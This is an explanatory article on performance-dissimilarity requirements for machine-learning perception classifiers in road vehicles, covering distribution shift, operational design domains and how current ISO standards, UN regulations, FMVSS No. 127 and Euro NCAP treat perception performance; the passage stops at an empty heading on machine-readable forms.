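# Performance-dissimilarity requirements for perception systems in road-vehicle safety standards

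## What a performance-dissimilarity requirement is

A performance-dissimilarity requirement is a safety requirement for a machine-learning classifier. It sets the classifier's minimum acceptable performance as a function of how far the test data differ from a reference dataset, usually the manufacturer's training data. The requirement is a curve or a short table rather than the single number used in an ordinary accuracy requirement. Its limits are strict for data that resemble the reference data and looser for data that differ more. Researchers proposed the idea in 2020 for classifiers in general. Road vehicles are a demanding use for it because a camera system developed on one set of streets is later used in other countries, in fog and at night.

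### Perception classifiers and their test scores

A car that drives itself, or brakes by itself in an emergency, needs a constantly updated description of its surroundings. Cameras supply images, often alongside radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). A perception classifier labels the objects in those images with categories such as pedestrian, car or stop sign. It is usually part of a detector, a neural network that also marks where each object is in the image. The software that plans the car's path uses these labels, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian the network has failed to label.

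Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians instead of writing rules for it. They gather images, annotators mark the objects in them, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs largely agree with the annotations. The engineers then score the network on a test set of images they have held back. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption behind that score, that the training and test sets are independent samples from the same distribution. If this assumption holds, the score is a fair estimate of performance on more data of the same kind, but it provides no information about performance on other kinds.

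A good deal therefore turns on which images are in the test set. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car-parts supplier Bosch, warn that a test set with too many large, unobstructed objects gives an unreliable estimate of performance on the road. An experiment by Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, puts figures on the problem. They trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes only, then tested them without further training on fog, rain, snow and night. The detector with the best score on clear images, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night. A test set with equal numbers of people from each condition would have given about 46%. All three figures are correct, and none of them means much without a description of the images. (The absolute levels are low because these are research detectors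 trained on some 12,000 images. The gap matters more than the level.)

Published benchmarks have the same limitation. The best image classifiers reached about 91% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that such scores come from test images that researchers assume to share the distribution of the training images. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a description of the conditions is part of any performance claim, and that extending the claim to other conditions requires new evidence. A performance-dissimilarity requirement includes that description as a number.

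### Distribution shift, and how it differs from leaving the ODD

This problem is generally called distribution shift, a difference in statistical make-up between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In what follows, x is an input, here an image, and y is its correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates three kinds of shift according to which probabilities change.

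- In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, but the pixels are very different. A blurred camera, heavier fog than the designers expected, or the import of a car built for American roads into Britain can all have this effect.
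- In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels p(y) change, while the objects under each label look as they did before, so that p(x|y) is constant. Outside a school at closing time, children on foot make up a far larger share of road users than in most training data, though each child looks no different. Hodge and colleagues also place the arrival of a new class under this heading. Electric scooters are the obvious road case: many detection datasets contain no scooter riders, and according to Abrecht and colleagues a network would generally class them as pedestrians.
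- In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same and the correct labels change. Suppose a manufacturer decides that scooter riders, whom its annotators used to mark as pedestrians, need a class of their own because they move faster. The images are identical the next morning, and some of the old answers are now wrong.

Real shifts usually combine these types. The imported car is driven among different road markings and a different proportion of cyclists. The distinction still matters when writing a requirement, because many ways of comparing datasets use only the images. With such a measure, a pure concept shift produces a dissimilarity of zero, however many labels have changed. A requirement based on it mainly protects against covariate shift, and somebody has to keep the labels up to date by other means.

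Two vehicle-safety terms are closely related to distribution shift. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, light and traffic, for which the maker designed a driving system. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) covers how to specify one. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but does not perform well enough. It defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2024), a glossary entry for automated mobility, gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

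An input can be inside the ODD but poorly covered by the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside it, but the network may not have learned that sign. The maker has promised that the car will cope with the European sign, and only a comparison with the training data, not the ODD description, can reveal that it might not.

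### The proposal and its formal statement

White, Hond and Asgari (2020) presented the idea in *Quantifying Dataset Properties for Systematic Artificial Neural Network Classifier Verification* at a safety-critical systems symposium in York. Their main contribution was a new measure of the difference between training and test datasets, intended to put performance figures into context. Based on this measure, they suggested that a system requirement could specify the permissible functional relationship between a classifier's performance and the dissimilarity of its training and test data.

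In 2021 the same group developed the suggestion into a process for verifying classifiers. The group reasoned that a requirement that sets only a level of performance can be met with an undemanding test set, which yields a high score but little assurance. The requirement therefore needs a second part that fixes properties of the test set. Candidate properties included dissimilarity to the training data, the amount of noise in the images, and how separable the classes are. Dissimilarity and difficulty are separate properties. A test set can be close to the training data and still be hard, for example because half the pedestrians stand behind parked vans, and a test set far from the training data can be easy. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Model Performance via Anomaly-Based Dataset Dissimilarity Measures* (Incorvaia, Hond and Asgari, 2024) uses dissimilarity to predict performance.

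In symbols, let R be the reference dataset, T a test set, and D a dissimilarity measure, that is, a rule that takes two datasets and returns a number saying how different they are. Let P(T) be the classifier's performance on T, on a scale where higher is better. The performance bound g is a function that gives the worst performance allowed at each dissimilarity. The requirement is then:

For every test set T with D(T, R) = d, P(T) ≥ g(d).

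The inequality sets only a minimum, so performance does not have to fall as d grows, and a classifier that does equally well everywhere passes easily. In most uses, g will fall or stay level as d grows. A pedestrian in fog deserves the same protection as one in sunshine, but g applies to only one component, and the vehicle as a whole can make up for weaker vision by driving more slowly or relying on radar.

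Taken literally, "every test set" makes the requirement impossible for any imperfect classifier to meet. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of pedestrians in daylight, and a tester builds a test set T from only the images in which it missed one. The classifier's performance on T is close to zero, even though T may lie very near R because it consists of ordinary daylight images. A usable requirement has to specify which test sets count, for instance sets above a minimum size that testers gathered by a stated sampling rule, without looking at the classifier's outputs.

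The choice of R matters just as much. If R is each manufacturer's own training data, the same night-time test set lies at a different distance for each manufacturer. For a company that trained only on sunny days, night images would be far from R and the limit there would be loose, while a company that also collected night images would face a strict one. The requirement would therefore reward narrow training data. A standard could remove this incentive by fixing a common reference dataset, but d would then no longer measure how unfamiliar the images are to the particular network under test, which was the reason for measuring it. Another option is to keep the manufacturer's data as R and separately limit how far any part of the ODD may lie from that data.

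### What other kinds of requirement leave out

The simplest alternative is a single threshold. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) assumes, as an example, that a driving network "shall not exceed 15% risk", where risk concerns wrongly classified pixels, and must keep at least 50% coverage, the share of pixels for which it still gives an answer. These two figures don't specify which images the network must handle. The paper counts a dataset as in-distribution if the network can meet both figures on it. That definition may be practical for the paper's purpose, but it wouldn't work in a performance-dissimilarity requirement. If good performance is what makes data "similar", the network meets the limit for similar data by definition. D has to be based on something other than the score that g limits.

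A much stronger alternative is to set a separate threshold for each named condition, such as fog or night. These thresholds are easy to understand, and a test engineer can film in fog. But a condition's name does not reliably indicate how hard it is for a given classifier. Mahin and colleagues found that detectors' average precision for people (a score that combines how many they find with how many of their detections are right) fell by about 35 to 49% at night and 9 to 13% in fog. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite order for traffic signs. Its system, which combines camera and lidar, missed 0.17% of signs at night compared with 0.67% by day, and 0.27% in heavy snow compared with 0.52% in clear weather.

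Part of the contrast comes from the task, since signs reflect headlights. Lazar and colleagues also suggest that slower driving at night and in snow gives the system more frames of each sign. They add that human checkers may overlook distant signs in the dark, so the true night figure could be higher. The studies also differ in their training data, which bears directly on the requirement. Mahin and colleagues included no night data in training, whereas Lazar and colleagues chose training data to cover all road and weather conditions. "Night" therefore refers to conditions far from the training data in Mahin's study and well within it in Lazar's.

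A list of conditions misses shifts that have no weather name. When Lazar and colleagues took a detector trained on a dataset from 14 European countries and ran it on their own data from more than 60 countries, average precision dropped from 0.55 to 0.38, although both datasets came from identical sensor configurations. In earlier work on pedestrian detection, *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reported that leading detectors did well on the dataset they were trained on and poorly on others. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), reported poor transfer even between two datasets that were very similar in camera position, image resolution and location. This last result shows that a list of conditions can miss a harmful shift, but it also means that a dissimilarity measure has to detect differences that people looking at the images would not notice.

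Conditions also combine. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested neural networks that steer a simulated car, and described each environment by scene, season, weather, time of day and the other road users present. Even its short lists of options give at least 96 combinations, too many to set a threshold for each. The effects of combinations also can't be worked out from those of single changes, because the effects did not add up. Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, while changing season and time of day together was especially harmful.

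They addressed this by reporting performance against k, the number of factors that differ from the training conditions. The result is very nearly a performance-dissimilarity curve, with k as the dissimilarity measure, and it clearly separated the designs. With three factors changed, networks using features from large pretrained vision models still succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the others fell below 50%. But k is a crude measure. A change from day to night reduced performance by about 31% and moderate rain reduced it by about 7%, yet both count as k = 1. A single limit at k = 1 that was loose enough for night would be of little use in rain.

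Worst-case robustness to small pixel changes is a different requirement. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, starts from the finding that slight alterations to an image a network classifies correctly can make the network misclassify it. To rule this out, the requirement is that the label of an image x stay the same for every image x′ whose pixels all lie within a small number ε of those of x. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove this property mathematically. A proof covers every alteration within ε, which testing cannot do. But fog or darkness changes most of the pixels in an image, and by far more than any ε small enough for the proof to succeed. The guarantee also covers only the particular images someone has checked, and it can hold for all of them while the classifier fails on a foggy street. Worst-case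 robustness therefore complements a performance-dissimilarity requirement but cannot replace one.

### A pedestrian classifier with three bands

Suppose a manufacturer trains a camera-based pedestrian classifier mostly on daylight images from one country. The classifier's performance P is the share of real pedestrians it recognises, or one minus its miss rate. The reference dataset R is the training data. The measure D runs from 0, meaning no measured difference between the test set and R, to 1, the greatest difference on its scale. The requirement sets a single limit for each of three dissimilarity bands, which are ranges of d, rather than using a smooth curve.

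| Dissimilarity d | What such a test set might contain | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | daylight images from other streets in the same country | at most 1 − g₁ |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | rain, light fog, or daylight in a neighbouring country | at most 1 − g₂ |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | unlit roads at night, dense fog | at most 1 − g₃ |

The limits satisfy g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ g₃, and a value on a boundary belongs to the higher band. The middle column is only a guess at where such images would fall. The measured value of D determines a test set's band, regardless of the reported weather. If the maker retrains with many night images, night-time test sets should therefore move up the table to a stricter limit.

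Above a dissimilarity of 0.8, the requirement sets no limit. This means that nobody has established how well the classifier performs on such data, so the vehicle needs another safeguard there, such as a safe stop.

A test set that mixes conditions can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night, and nine-tenths of the pedestrians in a test set appear in daytime images. The overall figure is 91.5%. With so few night images, the set could well have a dissimilarity below 0.2, and if g₁ were 90%, the classifier would pass despite missing 40% of pedestrians at night. Testers should therefore limit each test set to one kind of condition and compute D and the miss rate for each set.

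## What the standards and test programmes ask of perception now

No published road-vehicle standard, regulation or rating protocol appears to set limits on a classifier's performance as a function of measured dissimilarity, though some contain parts of such a requirement. The vehicle-safety standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) direct manufacturers to examine how perception performs in difficult conditions, but let them decide the acceptable error rate. Emergency-braking rules and Euro NCAP's safety ratings set performance targets, including some for darkness, but these apply to the whole car and identify conditions by name or light level, without reference to the training data.

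### Faults and performance insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the main series on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, such as a memory error that corrupts a network's parameters. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in fog while running exactly as its engineers built it has not malfunctioned in this sense, and the series sets no limit on how often that may happen. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it.

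At the highest integrity level, Part 5 of the series offers a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that would violate a safety goal. Engineers can estimate this rate from the failure rates of individual chips and connectors. There is no comparable table of how often neural networks overlook people in fog, because that rate depends on the network, its training data and the fog.

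The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is under revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2026) records a second working draft, on which comments closed in March 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the subjects the new edition has to cover. However, the scope ISO gives for the draft still covers only malfunctioning behaviour, so a limit on a fault-free classifier would fall outside it.

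It would clearly fall within ISO 21448. The standard lists a lack of robustness to varied sensor inputs or diverse environmental conditions among the causes of hazardous behaviour, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The manufacturer first specifies the function and identifies the hazards it could create. It then sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, and looks for weaknesses in the sensors and algorithms and for conditions that could trigger them. For a pedestrian classifier, the weakness might be poor recognition at low contrast, and the triggering condition might be fog at dusk. If the car's response is unacceptable, the manufacturer improves the system or restricts its use, for instance by making it unavailable in fog.

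Testing under ISO 21448 has two parts. For known hazardous scenarios, such as fog at dusk, the manufacturer checks the sensing, the planning and the complete vehicle. For unknown ones, it has to estimate the remaining risk, for example through long-term driving on public roads. A performance-dissimilarity requirement would fit most easily into the sensing checks for known scenarios. It could also help with unknown ones, since a batch of road images can lie far from the training data even when nobody has identified what is unusual about it.

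The standard defines an acceptance criterion as one representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. The criterion can be qualitative or quantitative, but the standard does not set a value for it. One of its examples derives a reasonable risk of "one accident per X km" from traffic statistics and leaves X unspecified. The developer has to supply the value and then work out what it implies for the miss rate of a single component.

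ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025. Study of a working draft of the second edition began on 3 July 2026, according to the project record, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026). The scope still describes a general argument framework and guidance, so adding a table of limits would considerably change the standard's character.

### Standards for AI components

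ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies both of these standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full international standard needs. It is the most natural starting point for anyone writing a performance-dissimilarity requirement. It has clauses on deriving safety requirements for machine learning, on metrics and threshold design, and on requirements for datasets and their verification.

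It also has a clause on refining the definition of the input space, the set of all inputs that the AI component may receive. Refinement helps when a classifier satisfies a requirement in only part of that space. Suppose a network recognises 98% of pedestrians, except when the sun is directly behind them. The manufacturer could restrict the 98% requirement to other images and rely on radar for the backlit ones. Dissimilarity bands also divide the input space, but by measured distance from the training data rather than by a description such as "backlit".

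The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft places out-of-distribution data and distributional shift, each with its mitigation, in Annex G. That annex is informative, which in ISO's usage means it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

According to the introduction to ISO's specification, AI has too many applications in vehicles, and is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The specification therefore focuses on a project-specific assurance argument, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. The manufacturer chooses the performance limits and must justify them in that argument.

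ISO lists the 2024 specification as "to be revised" and has begun work on a series of full standards. It registered the first two projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. A part on machine learning would be the obvious place for a performance-dissimilarity requirement.

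Two technical reports, both begun on 2 June 2026, could inform later dissimilarity requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), which is ISO/AWI TR 25026, and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). ISO technical reports provide information and cannot impose requirements. TR 25026 could therefore describe dissimilarity measures and report experience with them, but another document would have to make their use compulsory.

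ISO/IEC 24029, which is not specific to vehicles, deals with the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing robustness. Part 2, from 2023, covers the mathematical proofs described earlier. The user chooses which property to prove and how large a change to the image the proof must cover. Neither part sets a limit on how many pedestrians a car's camera may miss at night.

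### Safety cases for automated driving

The documents on automated driving rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, sets out what this argument must address, including the operational design domain (ODD) and the data behind machine-learning components. It sets no pass mark for perception. The manufacturer chooses the targets, and an independent assessor examines the reasoning.

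ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), published as ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance for level 3 and level 4 systems. At level 3 the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 no one has to be ready as long as the car is within its operational design domain (ODD). In the validation chapter, ISO labels metrics and the calculation of collision rates "example solution", so a manufacturer can follow the examples or demonstrate safety in another way.

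Governments have now taken much the same approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted international rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules come as two texts with largely the same content. A global technical regulation gives countries a model for their own law. A UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's approvals of a vehicle type.

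UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the rules' entry into force roughly a month away, but the formal timetable for No. 185 is longer. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless more than a fifth of them object. The six months end in late January 2027, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026.

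The rules require an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, adds that this benchmark applies within the system's ODD. The benchmark is demanding for the vehicle, but it doesn't translate directly into a miss rate. A human driver may see a pedestrian late and still stop in time, and so may a car whose camera misses the first few frames.

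WP.29's March session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), says the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation avoids a single performance metric. Auditors will examine the manufacturer's organisation and evidence, and the manufacturer must keep reporting after the cars are on sale.

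Because the benchmark holds only inside the ODD, the manufacturer's description of the ODD determines where it applies. The first versions of the rules did not address a taxonomy for these descriptions, which the working group lists as a future topic in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. Manufacturers can borrow one from a standard such as ISO 34503. Without a common vocabulary, one company may limit its system to "moderate rain" while another gives millimetres per hour, and an authority will struggle to compare their evidence. A guidance document for interpreting the rules is still in preparation and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

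China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for level 3 and level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules built on the global draft and added more detailed provisions.

### Emergency-braking rules and light

Regulators have set numerical requirements for automatic emergency braking, a task narrow enough to test on a track. The 02 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 152 and the American standard FMVSS No. 127, as issued in 2024, have very different requirements for darkness. The table shows their conditions for pedestrian tests. Lux is a unit of illumination, and 0.2 lux is roughly the light of a full moon.

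| Rule | Light in pedestrian tests | Weather | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 152 | daylight, above 2,000 lux | dry road, good visibility | impact speed below a limit that depends on the car's initial speed |
| FMVSS No. 127 | daylight, at least 2,000 lux, and darkness, at most 0.2 lux | no rain, snow or fog | no contact with the pedestrian dummy |

Regulation No. 152 allows a car to fall short of the required performance in other conditions, provided the system neither switches off nor unreasonably changes its control strategy. In the terms used here, the regulation has two bands, and the second has no numerical performance requirement, so a camera that recognises pedestrians well at noon but poorly at midnight can pass.

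FMVSS No. 127 fills in one of those missing numbers. It requires the car to avoid the dummy in daylight and in the dark, with headlamps on both lower and upper beam. It sets the same performance bound in both lighting conditions, with no allowance for poorer vision at night. The rule as issued gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The bound applies to the whole car, so a manufacturer can meet it with a better camera, brighter headlamps or an infrared sensor, or by relying more on radar. The test does not measure how well the camera's classifier works by itself.

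Both rules leave out rain and fog, which are hard to reproduce on a track. Neither rule refers to training data. If a network was trained largely at night, the daylight test might differ more from its training data than the night test does.

Driver control assistance systems steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. The UN rules for them, as published in EUR-Lex, use "the system shall" for requirements that a system must always meet and different wording for those that the system's boundaries may affect. The rules therefore allow for worse performance in difficult conditions, but they do not specify how much worse it may be.

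### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates car safety in stars, introduced "robustness layers" in its 2026 crash-avoidance protocol. Its ratings are not legal requirements, but manufacturers design for them. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a paper by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues for the 2026 ESV vehicle-safety conference, describes the layers and measures their effect on two sensors. One of the team works at Euro NCAP and most of the others work at the test company Applus+ IDIADA.

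A car is first scored in what the protocol calls the standard range, a grid of test speeds and impact positions under closely controlled conditions. The manufacturer predicts the car's result in each cell of the grid, and testers check a random selection. The robustness layers then vary the conditions. Some concern decision and control: a human drives in place of the steering robot, or the other vehicle's speed, acceleration, position or heading changes slightly. Other layers concern perception:

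- different types of vehicle ahead, or the same type in another colour or shape
- rain, fog, dirt, ice or humidity
- darkness at 1 lux, glare from the sun or from headlights, and clutter such as traffic signs or stationary pedestrians

For the control layers, testers generally repeat the manoeuvre on a track, and performance must not fall below the standard result. This has the form of a performance-dissimilarity requirement with a flat bound, except that the reference is a standard test rather than the training data. For most of the perception layers, manufacturers usually provide public-road data to show that the function remains available. The comparison is therefore loosest for fog and unfamiliar vehicles, which may considerably reduce a classifier's performance, and strictest for small changes in speed and position, which should have little effect on it.

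Perez and colleagues mounted one production camera and one long-range radar on a saloon car and ran the track-based layers for car-to-car scenarios. They compared each sensor's output with satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm, and measured the detection rate (the share of sensor readings in which the target appeared) and the errors in the target's position and speed.

Darkness had by far the largest effect. The camera's detection rate fell clearly, and its estimates of the target's distance and speed became less accurate. The radar does not use visible light and, as expected, was largely unaffected. Changing the target's heading also made the camera detect fewer cars at 100 to 150 m and estimate the distance of nearer ones less accurately. This conflicts with the scheme's design, because heading belongs to the control layers, which Euro NCAP did not intend to affect perception.

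In most runs with crossing traffic, neither sensor detected the other car early enough to show any effect, because both had too narrow a field of view for that manoeuvre. The lack of a measured effect in those runs is therefore not evidence of robustness.

Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by recalibrating the control software, without buying better sensors. The experiment supports this only for the layers it included. It did not cover rain, fog or changes in the target's appearance, all of which the team expects to have a significant effect. Appearance is particularly hard to test on a track because the targets are standard dummies, designed so that sensors recognise them. If someone repaints or reshapes a dummy, a network trained on real cars may no longer classify it as a car, and the failure might show only that the dummy was unrealistic.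 Testing a classifier on recorded images of real traffic avoids this problem, which is an argument for setting at least some limits on the component.

### Whether a standard should fix the number

The main argument for a numerical limit in the standard is that without one, manufacturers set the pass mark for their own products. Suppose two companies use similar cameras, but one accepts a miss rate of 5% on unlit roads and the other accepts 20%. Each has a coherent safety case in which radar and lower speeds compensate for the missed detections. An assessor can look for gaps in either safety case but has no outside figure to judge the 20% against. White and colleagues' warning about undemanding test sets also applies, because the company chooses its test set as well as its limit.

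The requirements for darkness show what a numerical limit can achieve. A car can satisfy Regulation No. 152 without any pedestrian test at night, whereas FMVSS No. 127 makes night performance a condition of sale. The camera results from Perez and colleagues suggest a real gap between day and night performance in current production hardware. It seems unlikely that every manufacturer would have adopted a no-contact limit for darkness without a rule requiring it.

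One objection to setting a single limit for a component is that vehicles differ too much. A miss rate that would be dangerous in a motorway car relying on cameras alone might be harmless in a slow shuttle with four lidars. ISO gives this variety as a reason for leaving detailed requirements out of PAS 8800. A camera limit strict enough for the motorway car would force the shuttle's maker to spend money for little gain in safety, while one loose enough for the shuttle would not make the motorway car safer. Standards could set different limits for different designs, but somebody would then have to classify the designs.

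Fixed numerical limits also become outdated. If the third edition of ISO 26262 appears in 2027, nine years will have passed since the second. A miss-rate limit based on the detectors of 2018 would have been far too easy to meet for years. Regulators can amend rules more often than that, and Euro NCAP revises its protocols regularly, so this objection is stronger against ISO standards than against regulations or ratings.

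Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024), in *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, consider it practically infeasible to compute risk metrics for networks with many layers. They recommend counting the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs instead. Their criticism therefore does not apply to a limit on the miss rate, because testers obtain a miss rate by counting.

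A dissimilarity limit faces a practical obstacle in the United States. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and manufacturers certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks compliance by buying cars and testing them. It can measure 0.2 lux with a light meter, but it can't compute the distance between a test set and training data it doesn't have. Under the UN rules, authorities examine a safety case before approving a vehicle and could ask for the dissimilarity calculation as part of the evidence. A numerical limit on dissimilarity may therefore be easier to introduce under the UN rules, even though they avoid fixed numbers.

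As a compromise, the standard could fix the form of the requirement and leave the values to the manufacturer. Every company would have to use an accepted dissimilarity measure, follow common rules for assembling test sets, and state its own bound g(d) with reasons. ISO 21448 already treats the acceptance criterion in roughly this way. Assessors could then compare different companies' curves, which they can't do today, although a company could still state a weak bound. Setting common minimum values would require evidence that a given dissimilarity means much the same thing for different networks. Without it, the case for standardising the form is considerably stronger than the case for standardising the values.

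## Specifying the operating conditions so that departure from them can be measured

Common rules for assembling test sets require a common description of the conditions the sets should represent. For road vehicles, that description is the operational design domain (ODD). A well-written ODD lets an engineer decide whether a given moment of driving lies inside it. A performance-dissimilarity requirement also needs a numerical measure of how much a batch of images differs from the training data, which an ODD does not provide.

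### Attributes, ranges and units

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which engineers usually cite as ISO 34503, provides a vocabulary for writing an ODD. It sorts operating conditions into three groups:

- Scenery elements have a fixed location, such as roads, lane markings, junctions and traffic lights.
- Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles such as fog, illumination and radio connectivity.
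- Dynamic elements are the things that move, which means the traffic (including pedestrians) and the vehicle itself.

Each group divides into finer attributes, and the maker chooses how much detail to give. Under ISO's rules, however, naming a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. A maker that permits "rainfall" without qualification has promised that the system can handle very heavy rain. If the system can handle only light rain, the ODD has to give a limit, such as ISO's example of 2.5 mm/h.

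Many of the units come from *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the first edition of the British specification PAS 1883. It suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h and heavy up to 50 mm/h. It defines daytime as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux, with a "low-ambient" category in between. A street whose lamps give 10 lux therefore doesn't count as night, although most drivers would call it night. Stating the lux value in the ODD avoids this confusion.

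A rain limit also needs an averaging time. One minute of rain at 32 mm/h followed by nine minutes at 2 mm/h averages 5 mm/h, which meets a limit of 7.6 mm/h over the ten minutes but far exceeds it in the first minute. Khastgir requires the ODD to specify both the time interval and the area of the measurement. For fog, the specification recommends the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. This measure suits cameras but gives little information about how fog affects radar, which works at other wavelengths.

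The British standards body BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using the international standard ISO 34503. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) removes the material that ISO 34503 replaced and adds examples. The scope of BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes detailed examples for wind and rain, and extra attributes for vulnerable road users. These attributes matter for a pedestrian classifier because an ODD that lists only "pedestrians" doesn't specify whether the training data need to include wheelchair users.

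Some conditions are acceptable only in combination with others. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A checklist with one row per attribute can't easily express these combinations, so Khastgir also shows an ODD written as sentences, one of which rules out motorways in rain.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. A shuttle designed for moderate rain may be used in a city with violent storms. The maker then has to plan a safe response, such as stopping, for weather that the ODD excludes.

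### A small ODD for the pedestrian classifier

Suppose the car with the pedestrian classifier has the ODD below. The entries are the highest permitted speeds, and the values are illustrative.

| Light on the road | Rain below 2.5 mm/h | Rain from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| above 2,000 lux | 70 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 1 to 2,000 lux | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
| below 1 lux | 30 km/h | outside the ODD |

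Rainfall rate is a one-minute average, and any rate above 7.6 mm/h is outside the ODD regardless of light. The ODD allows darkness or moderate rain, but not both together.

The speeds determine how far away the classifier has to recognise a pedestrian. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 48 m to stop from 70 km/h, 26 m from 50 km/h and 11 m from 30 km/h. Pedestrians are harder to recognise in dark images, but the classifier only has to recognise those closer to the car. A miss rate that counted every pedestrian out to 48 m would be too strict in the dark, and one that counted only those within 11 m would be far too lenient by day. The ODD therefore affects how testers should calculate P as well as which images they collect.

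Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, show how a manufacturer might derive limits on operating conditions. They take a minimum forward detection range of 150 m at 130 km/h from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. In a driving simulator, a camera detected a vehicle ahead at up to 204.8 m by day but only 135.0 m at night, so their camera-only car is not allowed to use automated lane keeping at night. Adding a lidar raised the night range to 193.4 m, enough to remove the restriction. A lower speed limit at night could also work, since the regulation requires less range at lower speeds.

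Maximum range is a limited basis for a classifier's ODD because it doesn't show how often the system misses objects within that range. It was also measured with a vehicle as the target, and a pedestrian is smaller. For the ODD in the table, the maker would need miss rates for pedestrians at each stopping distance.

### Machine-readable forms

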